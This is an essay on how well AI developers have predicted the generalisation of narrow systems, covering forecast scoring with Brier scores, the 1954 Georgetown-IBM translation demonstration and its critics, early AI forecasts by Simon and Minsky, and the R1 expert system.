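# How accurately AI developers forecast the generalisation of narrow systems beyond their domains

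## What a forecast of generalisation is and how to score it

Developers have mostly built artificial intelligence (AI) programs for one job at a time, such as translating from one language into another, choosing the parts for a computer order, or spotting disease on a chest X-ray. Once a program does its job, its developer usually has an opinion about what else it will work on. For a program that reads chest X-rays, that could be X-rays from another hospital or scans of other organs. Developers have given such opinions to funders, customers, journalists and one another since the 1950s.

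AI developers seldom said exactly what they were claiming, so it is hard to establish how often they were right. A narrow system is an AI program built or trained for one task or one limited field. Its domain is the range of inputs, tasks and conditions for which its developers made and tested it. Generalisation means working on cases or tasks outside that domain.

### Degrees of generalisation

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) ranks generalisation by how much new cases differ from earlier ones. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly by working through every possible game. Its programmer could have listed every situation beforehand. The next level is local generalisation, or robustness, as when a program trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs sorts new photographs of the same sort. Broad generalisation,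 or flexibility, covers a whole family of tasks and surroundings, including ones the builders could not foresee, without human help. Chollet's example is a robot that enters a kitchen it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. The highest level is extreme generalisation, which Chollet calls generality when it covers the range of human experience. At this level, the new task shares only abstract features with anything that came before, as when a taxi driver takes up beekeeping. The only examples Chollet could give of extreme generalisation were living things.

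A builder who says "it generalises" may mean any of the upper three, and getting from one to another can take a great deal of work. Mathematics helps mainly with robustness. The standard theories of machine learning assume that new data resemble the training data. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) points out that no guarantee exists in the general case for data that differ. Theory and a test set can therefore support a claim that a program will handle more photographs of the same kind, but a claim about unfamiliar kitchens depends on judgement.

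Chollet also separates situations that are new to the system from situations that are new to both the system and its developer. The difference matters a lot for programs made of hand-written rules, such as Evans's ANALOGY, which solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests in the 1960s. The developer of such a program can work out how to solve that kind of puzzle and write the solution into the code, so in Chollet's view it is the developer who passes the test. The program's success is good evidence of the developer's foresight but poor evidence about cases the developer never imagined, which are usually the ones a forecast of generalisation is about.

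In 2019 Chollet judged that arguably no AI system had yet reached flexibility, but that judgement is now out of date. The same paper introduced ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be new to any program that attempts them. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winning score on the private test of the second version rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. The third version puts a program into small interactive games with no stated rules or goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest, said the plan was to include hundreds of never-before-seen environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this version, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A contest entry described in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Its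 agents tried short bursts of moves and kept notes on which rules held. Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game takes much broader generalisation than sorting more pictures of cats and dogs, but it is still some way from working in a stranger's kitchen, and developers know the format of the games even when they have not seen the games themselves.

### Reach and later progress

Suppose a firm writes a program that reads handwritten delivery slips at its warehouse in Leeds, and it gets 97% of them right. The developer claims that the program will do just as well, unchanged, at the firm's eleven other warehouses. This is a forecast of reach, a claim about how far a system, as it stands, works beyond what anyone has tested. The developer also claims that within two years, with more work, the program will read doctors' prescriptions. This is a forecast of later progress, a claim that further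 work will remove a known limit, usually by some date.

Either forecast can come true without the other. If the program reads slips well in all twelve warehouses but still cannot read a prescription two years later, the builder was right about its reach but wrong about its progress. The program might instead fail in the second warehouse, where the clerks write in pencil and cross their sevens, but read pencil, crossed sevens and prescriptions after eighteen months and many thousands of new examples. In that case, the builder misjudged the existing program but correctly predicted later progress.

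A forecast of the current program's reach is easy to confuse with a forecast of later progress, and a builder under pressure has a reason to confuse them. When the program fails in the second warehouse, the builder can change "it will read the slips" to "the next version will read the slips", replacing a claim that has just failed with one that can't be tested yet. Anyone with a box of slips from another warehouse can test the current program's reach in an afternoon. Testing the forecast of later progress takes two years, and the outcome depends on money, staff and patience. If the firm drops the project after six months, it is not obvious that the builder was wrong. If the program does learn to read prescriptions because people spent two years rebuilding it, the credit for flexibility, in Chollet's sense, belongs to those people.

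Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divide predictions about AI into four types:

- timelines and outcomes, which put a date on a milestone;
- scenarios, which hold that if certain conditions are met, a certain result follows;
- plans, which hold that if someone carries out a given plan, it will reach its goal;
- issues and metastatements, which concern problems with an approach or the state of the whole field, and include claims that something is impossible.

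A forecast of later progress is usually a timeline based on a plan. A forecast of reach is closest to a scenario, in which the system will work if someone installs it in a particular new setting, so nobody can score the forecast until someone does. Claims that a method will never get past some limit belong to the fourth type. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who attacked AI research from 1965 onwards, mostly made claims of this type, and they should be scored in the same way as the optimists' claims.

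### Fixing the claim

Armstrong and colleagues count a statement as a prediction only if events could show it to be false. "By the end of next year the program, unchanged, will read at least 95% of slips at all twelve warehouses" qualifies, but "It handles handwriting" is too vague. Making a vague claim testable takes some honesty, because scorers may be tempted to interpret an opponent's claim so strongly that it fails, or a friend's so weakly that it can't. Armstrong and colleagues aim for the most reasonable interpretation that could still turn out to be false.

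Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, collected old forecasts that differ in how easily they can be scored. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is hard to score, because it doesn't define how many robot services count as "many" or whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would qualify as "high-IQ".

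For AI programs, the claim also has to state the test conditions, because they can change the result considerably. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol before and after the company changed two settings to let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's. A forecast that "the model will fail at these games" would have been right or wrong depending on these settings, which most forecasters would not have thought to mention.

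Armstrong and colleagues judge a forecast by its original wording and set aside the forecaster's later explanations. For example, Dreyfus later said he had never called the achievements of AI impossible, but they relied on his 1965 paper, which strongly suggests that progress had a limit and that the limit might be near.

Someone other than the forecaster should score a forecast. In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for 2009, and assessments he commissioned found 102 of 108 correct. Armstrong and colleagues split the book's predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true". The two exercises divided the text differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but no way of counting statements plausibly explains so large a gap. Armstrong and colleagues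 still thought 42% impressive for such specific predictions.

### Bias, calibration and the Brier score

Scoring a forecaster requires knowing how confident they were in each claim as well as how many claims were right. As Muehlhauser notes, getting half right is a fine result for someone who gave every claim a 50% chance, but a bad one for someone who gave them all 90%. The usual measures come from weather forecasters, who have dealt with this problem for longer than anyone.

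The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, defines bias by comparing the average forecast with the average outcome. A builder who gives an average probability of 90% to claims of which 60% come true has a bias of 30 percentage points towards optimism. Calibration (weather scientists say reliability) is stricter because it requires agreement at each level of confidence. About 90% of the claims held at 90% should come true, and about 30% of those held at 30%. A builder can have no bias and still be badly calibrated, by being too sure of some claims and too doubtful of others. Overconfidence means being right less often than one's stated confidence implies. Professional forecasters can be overconfident too. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) examined 85 rain forecasts, and it rained in about half of the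 cases where the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more.

Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, also proposed a single number for the quality of such forecasts. In the form most people now use, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1, which goes to a forecaster who was certain and wrong every time. Answering 50% to every claim earns 0.25.

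Suppose a builder makes ten claims and six come true. If the builder gave each claim a 90% probability, each of the six successes adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the four failures adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, so the score is the average, 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by giving every claim 50%. If the builder had given each claim 60% instead, each success would add 0.16 and each failure 0.36, for a total of 2.40 and a score of 0.24.

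| How the builder held the ten claims | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All at 90% | 0.33 |
| All at 50% | 0.25 |
| All at 60% | 0.24 |
| The six that came true at 90%, the four that failed at 10% | 0.01 |

When someone gives the same probability *f* to every claim and a share *p* of them come true, the score works out as (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.6 the second part is 0.24, whatever the builder says. The first part is the price of miscalibration: 0.09 for the builder at 90% and nothing for the builder at 60%. It vanishes only when *f* equals *p*, which is why bluffing does not pay under this score. Brier told forecasters that anyone who wrote down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, was fooling nobody else. (Brier's own version added up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and would give 0.66 and 0.48 here.)

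A builder who gives every claim a 60% chance, as in the last row of the table, is perfectly calibrated on these ten claims but is of almost no use to a customer who wants to know which ones to rely on. A builder can also score well by making only easy predictions, such as that a program will keep working in the warehouse where it already works. Weather scientists therefore report skill, which is a forecast's accuracy compared with that of a simple reference forecast, such as the long-run average.

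Ten claims are also a small sample, and claims about one program are rarely independent. If the program fails on pencil in one warehouse, it will probably fail on pencil in the next three, so four failures may amount to one mistake. If the ten claims were independent and each had a 90% chance, six or fewer would come true only about once in eighty tries, but that figure can overstate the evidence against the forecaster when the claims are related.

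### Gaps and distortions in the record

Almost none of this arithmetic is possible for the historical cases, because developers rarely gave probabilities for their claims. Muehlhauser found the same problem in long-range forecasting generally. Forecasters wrote "possibly" or "likely", or gave no indication of likelihood, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever checked the results. At best, we can judge most old claims about AI programs as right, wrong, or too vague to call.

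The surviving claims are also not a fair sample. Many builders wrote no forecast down, and people quote bold forecasts more than dull ones. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the forecasts in one much-used collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. An engineer who thought in 1985 that a program would work in one factory and nowhere else had little reason to publish that view. Researchers also face some professional pressure to claim that their systems generalise. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, found that generalisation was the third most common value promoted in highly cited machine-learning papers.

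Memory can also distort past forecasts, so what a builder recalls in an interview twenty years later is not a record of what the builder expected. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Afterwards, without warning, they asked the students to recall their own figures. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weak for events the students believed had not happened, and many of the original students never returned the second questionnaire.

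Hindsight also affects the people who score forecasts. Once everyone knows what caused a failure, it seems that anyone should have seen it coming. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that this bias makes people unduly harsh on others and that warning them about it has no discernible effect. The evidence is mixed, though. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce a related 1975 study by Fischhoff, of which one succeeded and two failed. Either way, reading what the forecaster knew at the time before reading how things turned out is a sensible precaution that takes little effort.

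It also matters who made the forecast. The programmer in Leeds might say that the program reads slips written in ballpoint. The manager might write in a budget request that it reads handwriting, a salesperson might claim that it reads anything, and a local reporter might write that it will replace clerks. Histories of AI tend to attribute all four claims to "AI researchers". When Muehlhauser checked the original sources, he found at least one famous forecast, printed in a magazine in 1970, that the scientist credited with it denied ever making. A manager's or salesperson's claim may be worth scoring, but if it proves wrong, that is weak evidence about the programmer's judgement.

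## From a working demonstration to a claim about a whole field

Many of the best-known forecasts in AI started from a program that worked on a small problem. The builders assumed that the problem they cared about needed only more of the same, such as more words in the dictionary, more rules or a faster computer. They estimated from their progress so far how long the rest would take, and named a date. An honest demonstration and correct arithmetic will still produce a wrong date if the remaining work is of a different kind.

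In machine translation, every step of this is documented. The builders gave their forecast in a press release in 1954, a critic published a detailed objection in 1960, and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported on the results in 1966.

### Russian into English, January 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. One of the translations was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". Léon Dostert, a Georgetown University linguist, had organised the experiment with IBM. In IBM's press release for the event, *701 Translator* (1954), he predicted that electronic translation in important areas of several languages might well be a fact in "five, perhaps three years".

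The program had a dictionary of 250 entries and six rules. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes how they worked. Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents, plus some code numbers. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle". A code on the stem made the program check the ending that followed, then print "angle" for *-a* or "coal" for *-ya*. Another rule swapped neighbouring words, so that *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general".

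Paul Garvin, the linguist who wrote the rules, kept them very simple. Each rule could use only adjacent items. None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or had a second clause, and nearly every verb was in the third person. The program did produce the English translations, and with a bigger dictionary it could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. But the sentences on general subjects, which the newspapers liked best, relied on dictionary entries and codes that Garvin had designed for the demonstration. In Chollet's terms, the developer had already seen every case.

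Dostert did caution that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and he called the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. His estimate of the remaining work was weaker. He thought scientific and technical literature might need as many as a hundred rules. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, reporters at the event heard that a hundred rules would cover 20,000 words, which is eighty times the demonstration's vocabulary with about seventeen times its rules. The estimate holds only if most new words behave like the 250 entries already in the dictionary, which Dostert and Garvin had picked to suit their sentences.

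Dostert also wanted the demonstration to attract money, and it did. In June 1956 Georgetown received a grant, formally from the National Science Foundation but in fact from the CIA, and put more than twenty researchers to work. Hutchins notes that they studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then dropped it. By January 1957, the earlier of Dostert's two dates, four groups at Georgetown were each trying a different method. The researchers did not drop the coding for lack of money, although Dostert could fairly have said in his defence that the grant came late.

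### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician whom MIT had hired in 1951 to study the prospects of machine translation, toured almost all the major American research centres in late 1958. He estimated that yearly spending on the subject had grown from about ten thousand dollars in 1952 to three million. Many researchers felt that a working system was very close. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) attributed this feeling to their having solved a large number of problems quickly and to output that an expert reader could often understand, but he wrote that the problems they had solved were "just the simplest ones".

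Bar-Hillel put his main argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and translating the sentence into most languages requires knowing which is meant. Readers immediately choose the playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. No translation program of the time contained this information.

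Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested resolving such ambiguities by looking at enough words on either side of the ambiguous one. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring their own knowledge to the text. A machine could process the whole paragraph about John without finding the size of a pen in it. A rule that translates "pen" as a writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby works for "The pen was in the inkstand" but fails for "The inkstand was in the pen".

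Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and even that would not be enough. A person who knows a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

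Bar-Hillel also explained why progress looked better than it was. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 81 renderings remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). But the available methods cannot settle those four words, so the work is further from finished than it looks. Bar-Hillel thought the real number of unsettled words was at least five or six. He borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the mistake of expecting the last 20% to take a quarter of the effort that the first 80% took. It takes many times that effort, and a few per cent can never be completed.

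Bar-Hillel also made a hopeful forecast that commercial centres where a machine drafts and a human editor corrects had "a serious chance" of becoming practical with the computers then in sight.

### The 1966 verdict

In 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Pierce was already a sceptic. At a 1961 panel, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually read, Pierce answered, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" (Muehlhauser 2016).

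ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee printed samples from four systems, and one sample listed the seeds used in a space experiment as "wheat, peas, onion/bow, the pine tree". The Russian word *luk* means both "onion" and "bow", and the program printed both meanings even though the other items in the list were plants.

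Machine translation corrected by human editors, the approach Bar-Hillel had hoped would work, also did poorly. The US Air Force was paying $36 per thousand words for it, while outside contractors charged $33 for ordinary human translation and one government service provided that for $16.

The committee also told readers to compare these samples with the sentences from 1954, which were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this was unfair because the later systems had to translate unprepared text, while the 1954 program translated only sentences its makers had chosen. This is a sound defence of the later systems. For the same reason, the 1954 output was little evidence of how well a program could translate unprepared text. Pierce made a similar point in a statement on research funding, saying that work with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in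 the past". Harvey Brooks of the Academy quoted the statement in a letter printed with the report.

ALPAC's report ended most American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. The committee was careful in its own forecast, granting that nobody could rule out sudden success. Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT, gave the committee what now looks like the best forecast of the period. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but he thought some basic knowledge was missing and that it was "anybody's guess" when anyone would find it.

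It took about half a century. From around 1990, researchers increasingly replaced hand-written rules with statistics drawn from large collections of existing translations. Google moved its public translation service to neural networks in 2016, and large language models now translate as one task among many. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that human reference translations are no longer the best in the yearly WMT contests, where systems translate the same texts and annotators mark the errors. The annotated contests cover widely used languages such as English, German and Chinese, so the finding doesn't show how well machines translate the many languages with little written text.

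Current models correctly interpret the box in the pen. They learn something like the encyclopedia Bar-Hillel thought impossible by training on text, without anyone writing it out. He was right that the methods of 1960 would not achieve the goal, but he was wrong to call it unattainable "altogether". He had also advised researchers never to let a machine choose between translations on the basis of frequencies alone, yet learning from frequencies on a huge scale turned out to be a large part of the solution.

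### Dartmouth, Simon and Minsky

The founders of AI reasoned much as Dostert did, but about a larger goal. In 1955 John McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months. They proposed to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these if a well-chosen group worked together for a summer.

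Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions very wrong, though they think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The proposers had built computers and programming tools, and Rochester had designed the IBM 701. They were used to making a simple model of a complicated problem and then improving it. Read literally, however, the proposal promises very little, since "a significant advance" on one of several problems is hard not to achieve. But the expectation behind it was not met, and the 1956 workshop solved none of the problems on the list. Fifty years later McCarthy said that the workshop had fallen short of his hopes because "AI is harder than we thought".

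Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell had written a program that proved theorems from a standard logic textbook, was more definite. In a 1957 talk he made four forecasts for the next ten years, which the table lists with the other dated claims.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: electronic translation in important areas of several languages | 1957–1959 | Unedited output still poor in 1966; neural systems in wide use from 2016 |
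| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will prove an important new theorem | 1967 | The program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, in 1996 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will write music that critics find of real aesthetic value | 1967 | No clear date; in 1997 an Oregon audience took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
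| Simon, 1957: most theories in psychology will take the form of programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Did not happen |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Did not happen by then |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | "Within a generation", so about 1997 | Did not happen by then |

Whether some of these forecasts came true depends on the judge. The Robbins conjecture is a fairly specialised piece of algebra, and someone who wants a more important theorem would have to wait for the general-purpose models of the 2020s. Chess is the clearest case, and Simon was thirty years out. Many early researchers cared about chess because they believed a program that played it well would contain the principles of intelligence in general. Deep Blue eventually fulfilled the forecast, but it played only chess, so it did not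 provide the general principles they had hoped for.

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do", and writers often repeat this as a forecast that people would have no work left. Muehlhauser quotes the full paragraph, in which Simon was discussing comparative advantage, the economic principle that people keep the jobs at which machines are least superior, even if machines are better at everything. Simon expected people in 1980 to still operate earth-moving equipment, do some kinds of problem-solving and serve customers face to face. The context makes his forecast about jobs much more moderate, but it does less to soften his technical claim, which he stated without qualification and which was false in 1980.

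The other quotation is from *Life* magazine in 1970, where the journalist Brad Darrach reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation made up. There are good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and wrote that Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, could explore the moon for months on its own. According to one historian, Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that nobody had demonstrated it to Darrach.

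That does not make Minsky a cautious forecaster. He later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take four to four hundred years, but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981. The 1967 forecast in the table comes from Minsky's own book.

Not everyone in the field shared Simon and Minsky's views, either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years. The largest group was right that it would not happen before 2022.

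### Why the rest was not more of the same

A demonstration on a small problem may give no sign of how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose a program must find the right sequence of actions, has ten choices at each step, and can check a million sequences a second. A three-step task has 1,000 sequences, which take a thousandth of a second to check. Ten steps take nearly three hours, fifteen take about 32 years, and twenty take about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three more steps in the same time. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion.

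In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked to review AI, argued that the field had disappointed mainly because of the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets larger. In his view, programs avoided this only when people had supplied enough knowledge of the particular problem to narrow the search, so success on one problem was poor evidence about the next. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the Dartmouth organisers already knew how inefficient exhaustive search was. Researchers had shortcuts that worked on small problems, but they did not know how well these would work on larger ones.

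Some failures had causes other than the explosion. A faster computer would not have helped with the box in the pen, because the program lacked a fact about the world and had nothing to search for. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott described how programmers could overlook such gaps in their own work. He complained that they gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then took the names as evidence of what the parts did. He suggested calling the main loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. He thought Newell and Simon had caused a lot of needless excitement by naming one of their programs the General Problem Solver.

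SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, is the usual example. It carried out typed English commands, such as picking up a big red block, in a simulated world of coloured blocks. It also asked what unclear phrases meant and answered questions about why it had moved something. Its vocabulary, which included "red", "big" and "pick up", covered everything that could happen on the simulated table. Armstrong and colleagues write that SHRDLU could not understand the same concepts in a more general setting. An observer who saw the conversation but not the code would naturally credit the program with a person's understanding of "pick up", which includes knowing that a block can be wet or glued to the table.

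People also misjudged which tasks were hard for computers. In the 1950s computers already did calculations that only highly trained people could do, so it seemed reasonable to expect that following a sentence or recognising a chair would be easier still. The roboticist Hans Moravec later observed that computers could play draughts like an adult but could not see or move like a one-year-old. Moravec's paradox, as people now call it, is that abstract reasoning needs little computation while perception and movement need a great deal. A forecaster who ranks the remaining tasks by how hard people find them will therefore underestimate how much work is left. Simon partly avoided this mistake in 1960, when he included responding flexibly to rough surroundings among the things people would continue to do.

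By the late 1970s many researchers had given up on general problem-solvers and turned to expert systems, which apply hand-written rules drawn from specialists in one narrow field.

### When a first step is evidence

Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy" for the reasoning behind these forecasts, but critics have meant different things by it. In 1960 Bar-Hillel objected that builders do the easy part first and then assume that the rest will go at the same rate. Dreyfus went further in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), arguing that talk of a first step already assumes that a last step exists, and that climbing a hill gives nobody reason to think they will reach the sky if they keep going. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described the fallacy as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general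 intelligence. Her examples were Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and the language model GPT-3, each of which someone had described as a step towards something much larger.

Deep Blue and Watson did not grow into general systems, but GPT-3's successors, which OpenAI built largely by extending the same method, are among the general-purpose models now used for a very wide range of tasks. At least one of Mitchell's examples was therefore a real first step, so we cannot judge a case by the label "fallacy" alone.

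A successful demonstration is evidence that a method will generalise only if a method that won't generalise would have been less likely to succeed. Suppose an observer in 1954 thought there was an even chance that Garvin's rules would extend to ordinary scientific Russian. Garvin had fitted the rules to the demonstration's sentences, so it was almost sure to succeed either way, say with a probability of 99% if the method would extend and 95% if it would not. Its success should therefore have raised the observer's estimate from 50% to only 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or 51%. Now suppose that a stranger had picked sixty sentences from Russian journals, and that the chance of translating most of them well was 60% if the method would extend and 5% if it would not. Success would then have raised the estimate to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 92%. These figures are invented, but the difference between 51%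 and 92% comes almost entirely from who picked the sentences.

It also helps to know whether each new case takes less work than the one before. One of the Georgetown researchers, A. F. R. Brown, developed procedures for a single French sentence, tried them on another, added whatever was missing, and went on to the next. Anyone working this way can count the additions. If the fiftieth sentence needs far fewer new procedures than the fifth, the existing ones may already cover most of the language. If the count stays level, a forecast of a hundred rules is probably too low, and the builder can find this out in weeks. The count is useful only if the sentences are typical, and it can still miss rare cases like the box in the pen.

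Dostert compared the 1954 program to the Wrights' first flight at Kitty Hawk in 1903, which lasted twelve seconds and covered 120 feet. Less than two years later, the Wrights flew 24 miles. The short flight was good evidence because the aircraft had to lift itself and stay under control in real wind, the problems that had defeated others. The 1954 program was weaker evidence because it was given only Russian that its makers had prepared.

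### What Dreyfus got right

Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that AI kept repeating a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would end the same way. He also expected good chess programs to be a long way off, and they were, although a program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967. His reasons have held up fairly well too. He argued that people use context to resolve ambiguous language and recognise objects by processes they are not aware of, and that the programs of the day had no counterpart to either. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak but concluded that it was largely correct.

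Dreyfus went wrong when he extended his criticism from the programs of his time to digital computers in general. He wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers should think about "non-digital automata". Digital computers have since beaten the best human players at chess and can now translate between languages. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, arguing that he was careless with words and often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one that followed the hand-written symbolic rules of the time. On that reading, he was right about the rules. But his advice to look beyond digital machines is hard to read so narrowly, and following it would have led researchers in the wrong direction.

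Claude Shannon came closer in 1961. He thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, one that spreads the work over many components, none of which does a simple, easily described job. He did not know how to design one and suspected it would be very difficult to invent. Modern neural networks fit his description well, except that they are software running on digital computers.

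## Estimating what is missing in one expert system, R1

In December 1978 John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on an expert system for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). (He is not Drew McDermott, who complained about misleading program names.) The system, R1, which DEC later renamed XCON, became a showpiece of the commercial boom of the 1980s. Unusually, its builder published his own estimates of how much was missing from it. He wrote his accounts in 1980 and 1981, so the earliest guesses are recollections. People usually remember their guesses as more accurate than they were, but McDermott reported several that were wrong.

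DEC let buyers of its VAX-11/780 computer choose from about 420 components. A typical system had about 90 of them, and most systems were one of a kind. Before assembly, someone had to check that the parts would work together, add any that the customer had forgotten, and decide where each one went in the cabinets. DEC had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for this job.

### Ordinary rules and special cases

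A rule in R1 is an if-then statement. The program keeps a list of facts about the order and the partly finished layout. At each step it finds the rules whose conditions all hold, picks one and carries out its action, which changes the facts and therefore which rules apply next. An average order took about a thousand steps.

One of R1's rules is roughly that if the current job is assigning power supplies, a module is already in a cabinet at a known position, the cabinet has room for that module's power supply, and the order includes an unused power supply, then R1 puts the power supply in that space.

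The technical report *R1* (McDermott, 1980) prints this rule next to its exceptions. If the module is a unibus adaptor, which connects devices such as printers, its power supply needs a particular regulator. One extra rule installs the power supply and regulator together, and another adds a regulator to the order if the customer left it out. When the ordinary rule and a special one both apply, R1 uses the special one because its conditions include more facts. Without the special rules, the ordinary rule would still have put a power supply in the space. The layout would have looked finished, and only someone who knew about the regulator would have noticed that it was missing.

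### "About half the knowledge"

McDermott spent five or six days learning the job from DEC staff and read two manuals several times. By April 1979 he had a prototype of about 250 rules that configured simple orders correctly. At first he "naively assumed" that he had extracted most of the relevant knowledge. When the prototype started on more complex orders, DEC's experts gave him strange looks and asked how R1 could have produced such output.

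McDermott guessed from the number and kinds of these mistakes that the prototype had about half the knowledge it needed, and he suggested that an adequate version would take four or five months. He writes in *The Formative Years* (1981) that this suggestion "somehow became a commitment". He was to deliver a program by the end of September that configured at least 75% of orders correctly and that people could easily change to handle the rest. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare.

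By then R1 had about 750 rules, so the prototype had held about a third of them, not half. Rule counts are a crude measure of knowledge, because some rules only print results or do housekeeping. But the rules for configuration itself also nearly tripled, from fewer than 200 to 480. McDermott was surprised to conclude that R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

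McDermott's estimate of the time R1 needed was much more accurate than his estimate of the knowledge it needed. One reason is that he had promised that R1 would handle only 75% of orders, which openly allowed him to leave many of the rarest situations for later. If he had promised 95% by September, the same misjudgement would probably have made him miss the deadline.

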